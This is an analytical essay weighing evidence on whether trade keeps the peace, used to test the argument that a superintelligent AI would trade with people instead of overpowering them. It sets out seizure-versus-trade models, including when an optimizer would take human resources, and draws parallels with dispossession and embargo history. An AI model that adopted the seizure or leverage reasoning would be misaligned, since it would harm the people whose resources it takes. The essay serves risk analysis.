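These results come from a model in which each government counts only economic losses and neither likes nor dislikes the other, which makes the governments similar to optimizers. Thoenig also gives a formula for wars in which only one side suffers damage, as when a professional army fights insurgents. If the average pair's trade is split evenly and the other values stay the same, the chance of a settlement drops to about 24 percent, because the stronger side has little to lose apart from its trade.

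To test the original model, Martin and colleagues used trade figures from four years before each observation and controlled for democracy, alliances, colonial ties and past disputes, among other things. They found both of the predicted effects, mainly among countries close to each other. They then calculated what the risk of conflict would have been in 2000 if trade had stayed at its 1970 level. For pairs less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the average results were:

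| Trade between the two countries | Trade with everyone else | Yearly risk of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 level | 2000 level | 4.46% |
| 1970 level | 2000 level | 4.81% |
| 2000 level | 1970 level | 3.41% |
| 1970 level | 1970 level | 3.67% |

By this estimate, thirty years of globalization raised the risk of conflict between near neighbours by about a fifth, from 3.67 to 4.46 percent. The effect was much smaller for countries further apart and almost disappeared beyond 2,000 kilometres.

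The evidence that trade with other countries raises the risk of conflict between two countries is stronger than the evidence that trade between them lowers it. The first effect appeared in nearly every version of the analysis. The second was only weakly statistically significant in the preferred version, and was not significant when Martin and colleagues compared each pair of countries with itself over time. They attribute this to poor trade records for countries in conflict. The estimated benefit was also small. Trade between the median pair, relative to GDP, had grown by 154 percent since 1970, but this lowered the risk only from 4.81 to 4.46 percent, a fall of about 7 percent.

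They also tried two instruments. One was the tariff cuts that the European Community gave to poor countries from 1971, which helped those countries trade with the outside world. The other was a pair of countries' distance from other large economies, since remote countries tend to trade more with each other. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig's *Make Trade not War?* (2007), an earlier version of the study, reports that both the peaceful and the harmful effect were strong with these instruments.

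In *Trade and War, Revisited*, Ito (2025) could not reproduce this result. Using the original code, Ito found that the variable for tariff cuts contained values such as 5 and 8, although it should count how many of the two countries benefited. After Ito corrected it, the instruments no longer predicted trade properly. In data for 1976 to 2014, trade from four years earlier did not predict disputes, although current trade did, with both effects in the expected direction. The different period may explain part of the disagreement, but the original results from the instruments now deserve little weight.

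Other researchers have found the harmful effect independently. Vincent Vicard (2012) studied disputes between 1950 and 1991 and found that a dispute was more likely to turn into war when the countries involved traded more with other countries, while trade between the two made no significant difference. Another study in Thoenig's survey found that trade agreements made conflict less likely between members but more likely between members and outsiders. This matters for premise 3 of the efficiency argument, that people are worth more to an AI as partners. An AI that could get the same goods from its own factories or from other AIs would lose less by ending the partnership, even if it traded with people as much as before.

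### Evidence from air routes

The newest major study, *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), analyses trade and conflict around the world from 1962 to 2014, using changes in air transport as an instrument for trade. From the 1960s, long-range jets and dedicated cargo planes made it cheaper to send goods by air. This helped some pairs of countries much more than others, depending on how indirect the sea route between them was.

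Air transport shortened the routes between some countries much more than others. Lithuania and Iraq are 14,000 kilometres apart by sea but less than 3,000 by air, while Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so aircraft made little difference to them. Neither governments nor merchants chose these distances, and air transport spread across the world for reasons that had little to do with relations between Lithuania and Iraq. If trade and peace both grew more among pairs like Lithuania and Iraq than among pairs like Germany and Norway, the trade probably helped to cause the peace.

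Christopher Meissner, one of the study's four economists, and Philip Luck summarized the results in *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They estimate that doubling the trade between two countries lowers their risk of militarized conflict by roughly 30 percent. The conflicts that did happen were also less intense. The results were the same in a second test, based on the Soviet Union's opening of its airspace in 1985, which suddenly shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia. Wesseler (2024), who also used air and sea distances, found that countries that gained more from trading with each other became closer politically, and that dependence was associated with fewer disputes and sanctions.

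The estimate of 30 percent is several times larger than the effect that Martin and colleagues found before they used instruments. Poor trade records would make estimates made without instruments understate the benefits of trade, and so would failing to allow fully for the fact that neighbours both trade and quarrel more. Reverse causation can't explain the gap, because it would make those estimates exaggerate the benefits. The new estimate may also be too high, because cheaper flights carried tourists, students, investors and diplomats as well as goods, and these travellers may account for some of the peace.

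The estimate describes what happens when one pair of countries doubles its trade, but aircraft brought each country closer to many others at the same time. Even if the estimate is exactly right, then, it does not show that globalization made the world more peaceful. CSIS argues that broad efforts to reduce economic integration will on average make conflict more likely. But if trade with other countries raises the risk of conflict between a pair, as Martin and colleagues found, the effect depends on whether the two lose trade with each other or with other countries.

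Thoenig also cites a study by Reshad Ahsan, Laura Panza and Yong Song that links the growth of Atlantic trade to a decline in conflict within Europe between 1640 and 1896. This link is harder to reconcile with the work of Martin and colleagues, since much of Europe's Atlantic trade was with other continents and should have made European states less dependent on one another. The trend alone would be weak evidence, because so much else changed in Europe over that period.

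### Why trade might keep the peace

Several newer studies bear on whether trade restrains governments by threatening them with losses or in some other way. Ito found that the link between trade and peace exists mostly among democracies. The estimated effect was about a quarter as large between a democracy and an authoritarian state, and it was not significant between two authoritarian states. Ito's explanation is that voters and companies can remove a government that starts a war with an important trading partner, while an authoritarian ruler can more easily ignore them.

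This is close to Montesquieu's view that commerce restrains a ruler only if the people who would lose can do something about it. But Feng and colleagues found some of the largest effects for China and Myanmar, which were authoritarian for all or most of the period they studied. One possible way to reconcile the two results is that authoritarian rulers also care about growth when their hold on power depends on it, as it arguably has in China since the 1980s.

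Institutions may matter as well as profits. Vicard found that customs unions and common markets reduced the chance of a dispute turning into war by about two-thirds, even between countries with the same amount of trade. Looser trade agreements had no such effect. The closer agreements have permanent bodies and regular meetings between leaders, which let governments learn what the others want and build trust. Countries that join a customs union may already expect to stay friends, but Vicard used an instrumental variable to allow for this. If the result is correct, the European Union owes some of its internal peace to its institutions, and two parties that only traded goods would not get the same protection.

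Trade may also change attitudes, as the supporters of doux commerce hoped. Feng and colleagues found that countries which trade more are less likely to regard each other as threatening rivals. A study of Chinese regions, cited in Thoenig's survey, found that foreign trade weakened nationalism, though nobody has shown that this prevented any conflict.

Saumitra Jha (2013) studied South Asian towns that had been medieval ports, where Hindus and Muslims had traded with each other for centuries. Between 1850 and 1950 these towns were five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots than other places, although European powers had broken Muslim dominance of overseas trade two centuries earlier. From 1950 to 1995 they still had half as many riots. The original profits cannot explain this, so something the trade created, such as local institutions or habits of cooperation, must have outlasted it.

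These findings support the hope that commerce does more than produce restraint, but they are less useful for the efficiency argument, which is supposed to work even for an AI that cares nothing for people. Voters, common institutions and softened attitudes depend on facts about human societies, and an optimizer with a fixed goal might not respond to any of them. Only the part of the effect that comes from the fear of losses applies directly to such an AI, and no study has measured its size.

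Commerce can also bring violence to people who occupy land that companies want. Tommaso Sonno (2020) studied Africa between 2007 and 2018 and found that foreign companies' operations increased conflict nearby, most of all where the companies acquired large areas of farmland. The people who had farmed the land were not the companies' trading partners, and the companies wanted the land more than anything those people could sell.

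### From relative to absolute risk

The importance of a 30 percent fall depends on how likely conflict was in the first place. Thoenig reports that in an average year from 1816 to 2014, 0.142 percent of all pairs of countries had a dispute at level 3 or above. Among pairs less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the figure was 1.886 percent, of which war made up 0.163 percentage points.

The table shows these figures after the 30 percent reduction and the resulting chance of at least one such event in 50 years. If the yearly risk is *r*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *r*)⁵⁰.

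| | Yearly risk | With trade doubled | Risk over 50 years | With trade doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any dispute, all pairs | 0.142% | 0.099% | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Any dispute, near neighbours | 1.886% | 1.320% | 61% | 49% |
| War, near neighbours | 0.163% | 0.114% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Doubling trade between the average pair of countries would prevent about one dispute every 2,300 years. For near neighbours, it would prevent about one every 180 years. Doubling trade between all of the world's more than 18,000 pairs would prevent about eight disputes a year.

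These are rough figures. The calculation treats every year as independent, while real disputes cluster among a few hostile pairs such as India and Pakistan, which had 38 between them. It also applies the same percentage to wars as to lesser disputes, which may be wrong. Ito's results imply a smaller benefit. Doubling the trade between two democracies lowered their yearly risk by about 0.03 percentage points, compared with an average risk of 0.44 percent for all pairs in that study. (Ito's own figure is 0.05, because it treats a doubling as a full unit on the logarithmic scale, though it is only 0.69 of one.)

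Whichever estimate is closest to the truth, trade leaves most of the risk in place. Near neighbours that doubled their trade would still have roughly an even chance of a militarized dispute within 50 years. A 30 percent reduction in an unknown risk is far too little to tell people whether an AI would spare them.

### Rare and very large wars

An average over thousands of disputes is also a poor guide to the worst wars. In most of these studies, a border incident between two countries in a given year counts the same as a year of world war between them. Suppose a century had 99 wars that each killed 10,000 people and one that killed 20 million. If trade prevented 30 of the smaller wars, it would cut the number of wars by 30 percent but deaths by only 1.4 percent. The death toll would depend mostly on whether trade made the largest war more or less likely, which can't be determined from a single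 war.

The best modern data, those of Feng and colleagues, cover the 53 years from 1962 to 2014, when the great powers did not fight a general war against one another. If the risk of such a war had been 2 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for the whole period would still have been 34 percent. If trade had halved the risk to 1 percent, the chance would have been 59 percent. One period without a general war is too little evidence to tell which risk is closer to the truth, and nuclear weapons could explain the absence of war just as well as trade could.

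There is no clear relationship between trade and disputes over a longer period that includes the two world wars. Thoenig shows that trade grew in the late nineteenth century while disputes were common. Trade and disputes both declined between the wars, and after 1945 trade grew while disputes became rarer. In the 1990s trade grew very quickly without an obvious fall in disputes.

Researchers can use a model to estimate the risk of wars that have not happened, but the estimate depends on the model's assumptions. Thoenig's model puts the chance that China and the United States would have settled any dispute in 2018 without a full-scale war at 100 percent, and the chance for Russia and Ukraine at 94 percent. Russia launched its full-scale invasion four years later. The invasion doesn't refute the 94 percent estimate, but it is a reminder that governments may want things other than consumption.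 By Thoenig's calculation, war between China and the United States would become possible again if the two governments together valued fighting at more than 1.6 percent of consumption, as they plausibly could in a dispute over Taiwan.

Lost trade may also matter less in the largest wars, because so much else is at stake. Glick and Taylor estimated that it raised the cost of the Second World War to the average belligerent by roughly a third. This was an enormous sum, but a government that had already accepted the war's other losses might still have chosen to fight.

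In Martin and colleagues' model, globalization makes world wars less likely even as it makes local ones more likely. If the world split into two hostile blocs, neither could replace its lost trade by turning to other partners, so more trade would mean more to lose. This argument is sensible, and a lower chance of world war could outweigh many additional border conflicts. But Martin and colleagues could not test this prediction, because the data they used to test the rest of the model covers 1950 to 2000, when there was no world war.

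## Comparative advantage when one party can seize instead of trade

Few of the countries in the statistics on trade and war could have taken over a trading partner's whole economy and run it better than its owners did. A superintelligence might be able to do both. Premise 3 of the efficiency argument is that people would still be worth more to it as partners than as raw material or obstacles. Defenders usually support this premise with the theory of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. A party has a comparative advantage in making a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than another party would. Even a party that is worse at making everything will almost always have a comparative advantage in something.

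### How both sides gain from trade

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a forum post, gives an example with two goods. A person needs 10,000 joules to make a hamburger and the same amount to make a cat video. An AI needs only 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video, so it is far better at both. But a person who makes a video gives up one hamburger, while the AI gives up four. Both therefore gain if they trade a video for more than one hamburger but fewer than four. If they trade a video for two hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

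Neither side has to like the other for this to work. But the theorem compares trade only with isolation, in which each side makes everything for itself. Another forum post, *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, points out that both sides must therefore be able to refuse to trade and be left alone. They must own themselves and keep whatever they need to live.

The post imagines an evil counterpart of Ricardo, in whose model the dictator of England has conquered Portugal. The dictator would still assign wine and cloth by comparative advantage, having each country make the good for which it gave up less of the other. But whether the Portuguese were better off would depend on what the dictator wanted, because their alternative to obeying would be death rather than self-sufficiency.

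### Seizure as a third option

In the hamburger example, the AI could make 500 videos with the energy a person uses to make one. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* supposes that the universe will last one more day, in which the person could make 100 videos, and concludes that the AI would try to seize the person's energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. This leaves out the trade the AI would lose. Buying those 100 videos would save it 1,000 joules, enough to make 50 more, while seizing the person's energy would let it make 50,000. The AI would therefore need a chance of success above one in 1,000, which is still very low.

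To compare the three options in a second example, suppose a community uses 1 unit of energy a year to live. It sells goods to an optimizer, which gains 0.3 a year from them, net of what it pays. The optimizer could turn the same unit of energy into goods worth 5.

| What the optimizer does | What it gains each year |
|---|---|
| Leaves the community alone | 0 |
| Trades with the community | 0.3 |
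| Seizes the energy | 5, less the cost of seizing it |

Trade beats isolation, as Ricardo's theorem predicts, but seizure beats both unless it is very costly.

The earlier comparison between V − C and S treated each of these as a single sum. Energy and trade both bring gains year after year, so let *v* be what the optimizer could make with the resource each year and *s* its yearly gain from trade. Let δ be the weight it gives to gains one year later, which makes a permanent yearly gain worth 1/(1 − δ) times its yearly amount. Seizing the resource costs C and succeeds with probability *p*, and a failed attempt ends the trade. The optimizer gains more by trying to seize the resource when

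*pv*/(1 − δ) − C > *s*/(1 − δ).

If δ is 0.95, a permanent gain is worth 20 times its yearly amount. The energy is then worth 100 to the optimizer, and trade is worth 6. If the optimizer were certain to succeed, it would seize the energy unless doing so used up more than 94, almost 19 years of what it could make with the energy. If the attempt used up 20, the optimizer would try at any chance of success above 26 percent.

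Patience makes seizure more attractive here, because the optimizer takes the loss from seizing once and uses the energy for ever. If δ rose to 0.99, it would accept a loss of up to 470. People sometimes expect a patient agent to protect a valuable relationship, and patience does favour trade when most of the value comes from people's continuing work, as in a modern city.

Fearon's model implies that some peaceful settlement exists whenever seizure would involve any loss, but the community might not survive that settlement. If seizure were certain to succeed but the optimizer would lose 20 in the process, it would accept no settlement worth less than 80. The community's trade is worth only 6, so it would have to hand over most of its energy. It could keep about 21 percent if it went on trading in proportion to the energy it had left, but its people need all of the energy to live.

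Seizure can be Pareto-efficient, meaning that any change that helped one person would hurt another. In *The Market and the Jungle*, Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli (2026) show this for a "jungle" in which the strong decide what the weak may have and nobody can pay compensation. With the same people in the same occupations, a market creates at least as much total value as the jungle, and usually more. They also show that nobody would prefer the jungle in the special case where everyone is identical. But they assume that people choose their occupations before they learn how powerful they will be. An optimizer that already knew it was the strongest would not have the same reason to prefer the market.

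### Treaties and land in North America

Yudkowsky cites the European settlement of North America to show that trade does not protect the weak. He writes that Ricardo's law does not imply that Europeans could enrich themselves by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* corrects him slightly. The law does imply that Europeans could grow richer by trading peacefully, but they might grow even richer by taking the land.

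Europeans both traded with Indigenous nations and seized their land. They bought furs and deerskins on a large scale, and colonists adopted some Indigenous currencies. At first the United States mostly bought land as well. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2021) reports that the federal government had concluded by 1790 that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. The government had little money and no standing army, and Indigenous nations were arguably stronger. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that an Indian war was "too serious a thing to risk" for the sake of a few intruding settlers. He reckoned that other Americans would pay a thousand times the value of those settlements in taxes.

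Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, explain the later shift from treaties to battles by the relative costs of fighting and negotiating. According to a summary of their evidence in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. Before the 1840s, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. The Mexican War then gave the country a standing army, so other people bore much of the cost of seizing land.

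The value of the land mattered too. The Cherokee in Georgia had productive farms, and prospectors found gold on part of their territory in the early 1830s. In 1835 a group of Cherokee signed the Treaty of New Echota, which was invalid under both Cherokee and US law, and the army later marched those who remained to Oklahoma. Officials also pressed Indigenous communities in Michigan to go west, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. Carlos and colleagues think settlers' weaker interest in the land probably explains why these communities resisted more successfully.

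Counting treaties and battles makes the early period look more peaceful than it was, because New Echota counts as a treaty. Some treaties also gave no protection. In 1851 more than 100 nations in California agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. The US Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost their land without compensation.

This history fits the condition for seizure well. Generations of trade did not protect Indigenous nations once their land became more valuable and easier to take. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the United States was not a single optimizer. The settlers who gained the land did not pay for most of the fighting, whereas an AI acting alone would have to pay for all of it and might hold back for longer. However, it would not need to persuade voters or a legislature first.

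### Why people don't trade with ants

When someone suggests that a superintelligence might trade with people, a common reply is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, argues that this reply gives the wrong reason. Ants could do many useful things, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, and people can't force them to do most of this work.

Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar. For $5 a day, such a colony might keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs. Even a simple bargain, in which the ants left a house and nobody poisoned them, would benefit both sides. People don't make either deal because they can't explain it to the ants. An AI could explain what it wanted from people, so it would not face this obstacle.

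Grace is right that communication can create a gain from trade, *s*, where there was none, but it does not prevent seizure. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, and they still used force to get work that they could have paid for.

The bargain with the ants also looks safe because ants have so little that people want. If a builder wants the ground under the nest, the ants keep it only if their cleaning is worth more than a house. People occupy much more land and use much more energy than ants do, so an optimizer might gain more by displacing people.

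Grace also concedes that ants can do things people can't, while AI may eventually do everything people can. She adds that AI might become very powerful before then, and that people might remain useful for a few niche tasks for some time. It is reasonable to hope for trade during such a transition, but her argument gives no reason to expect the trade to last.

### Horses after the motor car

In 1910 horses were still indispensable for farming, transport and war, but by 1960 their number in the United States had fallen by 85 percent. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how the economist Wassily Leontief used this decline in 1966 to illustrate what technology might do to workers. Horses still had a comparative advantage after tractors arrived, because there were some jobs for which a farmer would rather use a horse than tie up a tractor. But on most farms those jobs no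 longer earned enough to cover the horse's feed.

Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* points out that a century ago, economists could have reassured horses the same way they reassure workers, by saying that resources would always be scarce, so most horses would still have useful work to do.

Horses belonged to their owners and could not refuse the arrangement, so they were never trading partners, and their decline does not contradict Ricardo's theorem. If horses had owned secure pasture, they could have fed themselves without working.

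*You are not a horse*, an essay on economics, objects that comparing people to horses assumes machines will become perfect substitutes for people. This is a fair criticism of forecasts about the next few years, since most jobs combine tasks machines do well with tasks they do badly. It is less convincing for a superintelligence, which would do few tasks badly. Some people will still prefer a human nurse or musician, but an optimizer without that preference would not pay extra for one.

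### Scarce computing power and wages

Many economists reply that AI can't do everything at once, because computing power is scarce. A May 2026 Econlib article compares AI to a master weaver in nineteenth-century Lancashire. The master could wind bobbins faster than an apprentice, but left the winding to the apprentice to have more time at the loom. Similarly, computing power used to do a person's job could be doing something more valuable, so it may make sense to leave some work to people even if AI would do it better.

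Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect some demand for human work, as long as dividing the work takes little effort. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* gives examples where this condition fails. A person teamed with a chess program now does worse than the program alone, and doctors who use AI to make a diagnosis often do worse than the AI alone.

Even when hiring people is worthwhile, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee them a living wage. Econlib acknowledges this and cites a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker's skills. If an AI can do a clerk's daily work with $2 of computing, an employer has no reason to pay the clerk more than $2. The clerk may need $10 a day for food and rent, despite still having a comparative advantage in something. About a fifth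 of people in Africa are undernourished today, even though the theorem applies to them too.

An Econlib article questions whether computing will become cheap enough to push wages towards zero. The cost of running a system as capable as GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, fell 280-fold in about two years. But the article estimates that chip density can improve only about 140-fold more, because transistors on current chips are about 48 nanometres apart and the smallest possible gate is 0.34 nanometres wide. That estimate is too low, because shrinking everything 140-fold in both dimensions of a chip would fit almost 20,000 times as many transistors into the same area. Better software and more factories could lower the cost further.

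The article also predicts that demand for computing will grow as it gets cheaper, which would keep it scarce. That would support wages, but computing uses land and electricity, which people also need to grow food and heat their homes. If AI drove up the prices of land and electricity faster than wages rose, workers could become poorer even if everyone who wanted a job had one.

People who owned land or shares in AI companies might still live very well without working. The economists' reply therefore makes sense if courts protect everyone's property. But an optimizer that could overpower the courts would have the most reason to seize the same land and energy that gave people an income.

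### Trading with a possible enemy

Two parties may also be unable to rob each other today but expect to fight later. *Prudence versus predation and the gains from trade* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin, 2022) models this with two countries over two periods. In the first period, each country divides its income between consumption, savings and weapons. In the second, the countries may fight. If they do, all their savings go into a common pool, which they divide according to how well armed each is.

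Trade in the first period raises both countries' incomes, but it raises the smaller country's by a larger percentage. With the values that Garfinkel and colleagues use in one illustration, two equal countries would each gain 26 percent. If one country were nine times as large as the other, the larger would gain 6 percent and the smaller 84 percent. If it were 99 times as large, the larger would gain 1 percent and the smaller would more than triple its income.

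The smaller country spends a larger share of its extra income from trade on weapons. If the two countries are very unequal in size, the larger one loses more from its rival's new strength than it gains from trade, so it does better by refusing to trade. When they are close in size, both prefer to trade despite the danger. Britain traded with Germany before 1914, even though British banks and colonies were helping to supply the industry behind the German naval build-up it feared.

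AIs could be either country in this model. If they began with little property and sold their labour, as Barnett expects, they would resemble the smaller country and could use their earnings to become more powerful. People would then have a reason to limit trade with them. Later, an AI that owned much more than people did might refuse to trade because it would gain almost nothing and would be helping a possible enemy. The model can't show how likely a conflict is, since Garfinkel and colleagues treat its probability as fixed.

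Other models give different results depending on what the two sides sell. *Interstate Conflict and International Trade* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) describes two countries that both claim the same land. If trade raises the price of goods that need a lot of land, the land becomes more valuable and both countries arm more heavily, sometimes so much that they would be better off without trade. But if they mainly trade with each other, each has a reason to arm less, because taking the other's land would reduce the other's output and make imports from it more expensive.

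Garfinkel and Syropoulos report one result that favours the defenders of premise 3. They find that if a war would do little damage, peace is more likely to last between very unequal countries than between similar ones. Similar countries spend heavily on arming against each other, so each would save a lot by permanently defeating the other. A superintelligence might spend so little on guarding against people that defeating them would save it almost nothing. But the countries in this model start with some undisputed resources, and people might have nothing that a superintelligence could not take.

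## How trade dependence becomes leverage or comes to an end

Even an optimizer that could overpower people might need them for a time to run power stations or repair machines. It would then have a reason to leave them alone, much as a country has a reason not to attack its only supplier of oil. But dependence can change, and the side that needs the other less can demand more. The more dependent side may then look for a new supplier or try to seize the supply.

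### One-sided dependence

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), Albert Hirschman, the historian of doux commerce, examined how Nazi Germany gained influence over its smaller neighbours through trade. In 1938 Germany supplied 52 percent of Bulgaria's imports and bought 59 percent of its exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's trade in either direction. The two countries were interdependent, but Germany could easily have replaced Bulgaria, which had no substitute for Germany as a trading partner.

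Hirschman described two ways trade adds to a state's power. The supply effect gives the state goods that make it stronger in a war. The influence effect gives it a hold over its partners because it can threaten to stop trading with them. This hold grows with the partner's gains from trade. Germany often paid above the world price for farm produce from south-eastern Europe, which made it harder for governments there to turn to other customers. The gains from trade, which are a reason for peace in premise 3 of the efficiency argument, also let the less dependent side demand more.

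In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman used the term "weaponized interdependence" for leverage that comes from controlling a network. For example, banks around the world send payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium. A government with authority over such a hub can monitor what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012 the European Union required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks under sanctions, and Iran then struggled to collect payment for its oil. Having many trading partners gives a country little protection if they all use the same hub.

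The economist Barry Eichengreen applies Hirschman's ideas to recent policy in an article published by interest.co.nz. He notes that the United States exploited Russia's dependence on international finance after the invasion of Ukraine, and that countries are now stockpiling rare earths. Manufacturers need these metals for the magnets in electric motors and guided missiles, and China refines around 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025 China responded to American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven of them. Some carmakers outside China had to halt production within weeks, and in the talks that followed the United States relaxed some of its own export restrictions.

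Using trade dependence as leverage encourages the other side to become less dependent. Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat. Japan then helped finance an Australian producer and reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent.

A shipping route is harder to replace. In 2024 about a fifth of the oil the world consumed passed through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. Iran exports its own oil through the strait, so closing it to everyone would hurt Iran too. Iran would lose much less by threatening other countries' tankers while letting its own through, unless its enemies blockaded Iranian tankers in return.

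### Why expectations matter

In Copeland's theory, peace depends on the trade a state expects. In a roundtable with McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*), Copeland explains dependence with an example. States X and Y each produce 100 units without trade. Trade raises Y's output to 110, but Y's industries come to rely on foreign materials and customers. If X later stops trading, Y's output falls to 85. Y's dependence is the full 25-unit gap between 110 and 85. X is less dependent, because trade raises its output to 107 and a break would reduce it to 95, a gap of 12.

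Suppose that war would leave either state with the equivalent of 95 units, after its losses, and let *q* be the probability that trade continues. To Y, peace is worth

110*q* + 85(1 − *q*) = 85 + 25*q*.

Peace is worth more than 95 to Y only if *q* is above 0.4. If Y comes to believe that trade has only a 30 percent chance of continuing, peace is worth 92.5 and Y prefers to fight, even if trade is still at its peak. X would not gain from war however pessimistic it became. Y would not have gained from war either if it had never traded, because it would still be producing 100. In this example, trade gives Y a reason to keep the peace until Y stops trusting X, when its dependence on trade becomes a reason to fight.

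Patrick Shea, a critic in the roundtable, points out that a state that has lost its trade can rebuild the industries it gave up and eventually return to 100. Copeland replies that its rivals would have grown by then, perhaps to 120 or 130, and might threaten its survival. His reply works for a state that fears attack, but less well for one that mainly wants to be comfortable.

Benjamin Fordham objects to Copeland's evidence. It covers great-power crises and wars and the years leading up to them, but leaves out relationships that stayed peaceful, such as that between Britain and the United States after 1896. These cases can show that fear of losing trade sometimes leads to war, but not how often trade prevents it. Copeland also has no direct measure of what leaders expected, so he infers it from documents.

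### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil in 1941. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) reports that 75 to 80 percent of these imports came from the United States, which produced 63 percent of the world's oil and could easily do without its Japanese customers. The only other convenient source was the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia), which produced just 3 percent of the world's oil, but enough to meet Japan's needs.

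Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the United States used its leverage gradually. In 1940 it restricted exports of aviation fuel and scrap iron. Early in 1941 it also restricted copper exports, which had met 80 percent of Japan's needs. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, within reach of the Indies, and President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. He intended to let some oil through, keeping a "noose around Japan's neck" and giving it a jerk now and then. But officials led by Dean Acheson at the State Department refused every application to buy oil, and Roosevelt did not overrule them when he found out. Britain and the Netherlands froze Japanese assets too, and Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade.

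Acheson did not think any rational Japanese leader would attack a country so much stronger than Japan. According to a 1941 State Department memo, Japan was less likely to respond to an oil embargo by promptly attacking the Indies, because Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had left it open to attack from all sides. Roosevelt was less confident, and had said in October 1940 that cutting off the oil would force Japan to attack the Indies.

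Japanese leaders also knew how much stronger the United States was. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, said he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in a war that lasted two or three years. Yet not fighting looked worse. According to Record, Japan had enough oil for 18 to 24 months of normal consumption, and less if it fought a major campaign. In a September 1941 speech held by JACAR, a Japanese historical archive, the war minister told students to economize because fuel was short. The head of the government's planning board expected Japan to collapse within two years under the blockade.

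Japanese planners also expected their navy to fall further behind the American fleet, from about 70 percent of its tonnage in late 1941 to 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. They hoped the United States would tire of fighting from island to island and agree to a settlement, as they did not expect to conquer it.

The United States offered to restore trade if Japan withdrew from China and Indochina. Japanese leaders feared that the Americans would then demand Manchuria and Korea as well, and an agreement would have left Japan dependent on the United States for oil. This was a commitment problem, because the United States could not bind itself to keep supplying oil once Japan had given up its conquests. Japan attacked in December, while it still had fuel.

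The embargo was one of several reasons Japan went to war. Morton shows in *Japan's Decision for War* that expansion into south-east Asia had been official policy since 1936. In December 1940 the army ordered three divisions to train for the tropics, and a month later Yamamoto began work on the Pearl Harbor attack, at least six months before the embargo. Record also blames national pride, racism and ignorance on both sides. Fordham adds that assassinations had helped put uncompromising men in charge, and that other leaders might have chosen differently.

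Copeland accepts that Japan would probably have attacked the Soviet Union if Roosevelt had restored its oil supply. He argues, controversially, that Roosevelt kept the embargo to prevent this, because he wanted the Soviet army free to fight Germany. If Copeland is right, the embargo affected whom Japan fought more than whether it went to war.

Dependence had restrained Japan to some extent. In the summer of 1941 its naval chief of staff, Admiral Nagano, advised the emperor to leave the alliance with Germany and reach an agreement with Washington, because the fleet had oil for only a year and a half of war. The government tried several times to negotiate an end to the sanctions. But a threat to stop trading works only while the other side can keep its trade by behaving well. After the embargo, Japan had little American trade left to lose by attacking.

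### Germany and Russian gas

Germany hoped that trade would moderate Russia's behaviour. In 1970 West Germany agreed to supply steel pipes to the Soviet Union in return for gas, and German politicians later called the policy *Wandel durch Handel*, or "change through trade". In 2021 Russia supplied more than half of Germany's imported gas, about half of its imported hard coal and about a third of its imported oil. Russia depended on this trade too. Europe bought nearly three-quarters of Russia's gas exports and about half of its crude oil exports, and oil and gas brought in more than a third of the Russian government's revenue.

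This dependence was much more mutual than Japan's, but Russia invaded Ukraine, not Germany. Ukraine sent about a quarter of its exports to Russia in 2012, but the share fell after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and was about 5 percent by 2021. The invasion is therefore weak evidence about what close trade between two enemies can achieve, and better evidence against the hope that trade with one country will make a government behave well towards others.

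German policy may even have made Ukraine less safe. Much of Russia's gas had reached Europe through Ukrainian pipelines, which gave Russia a reason to avoid a war there. The first Nord Stream pipeline, which opened under the Baltic Sea in 2011, let Russia send gas directly to Germany. Germany approved a second one after Russia annexed Crimea, though it never went into service.

German leaders expected different things from trade. Angela Merkel said after leaving office that she had never believed trade would change Russia, but had wanted to keep a connection with a nuclear power. Many others thought Russia would not risk losing its best customers, since it had kept delivering gas throughout the Cold War.

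We know less about what Vladimir Putin expected than about the discussions in Tokyo. Russian forces seem to have planned to take Kyiv within days. Europe had continued to buy Russian gas after 2014, so Putin had some reason to think it would do so again. If he expected this, Europe's dependence made him think he would lose less by invading.

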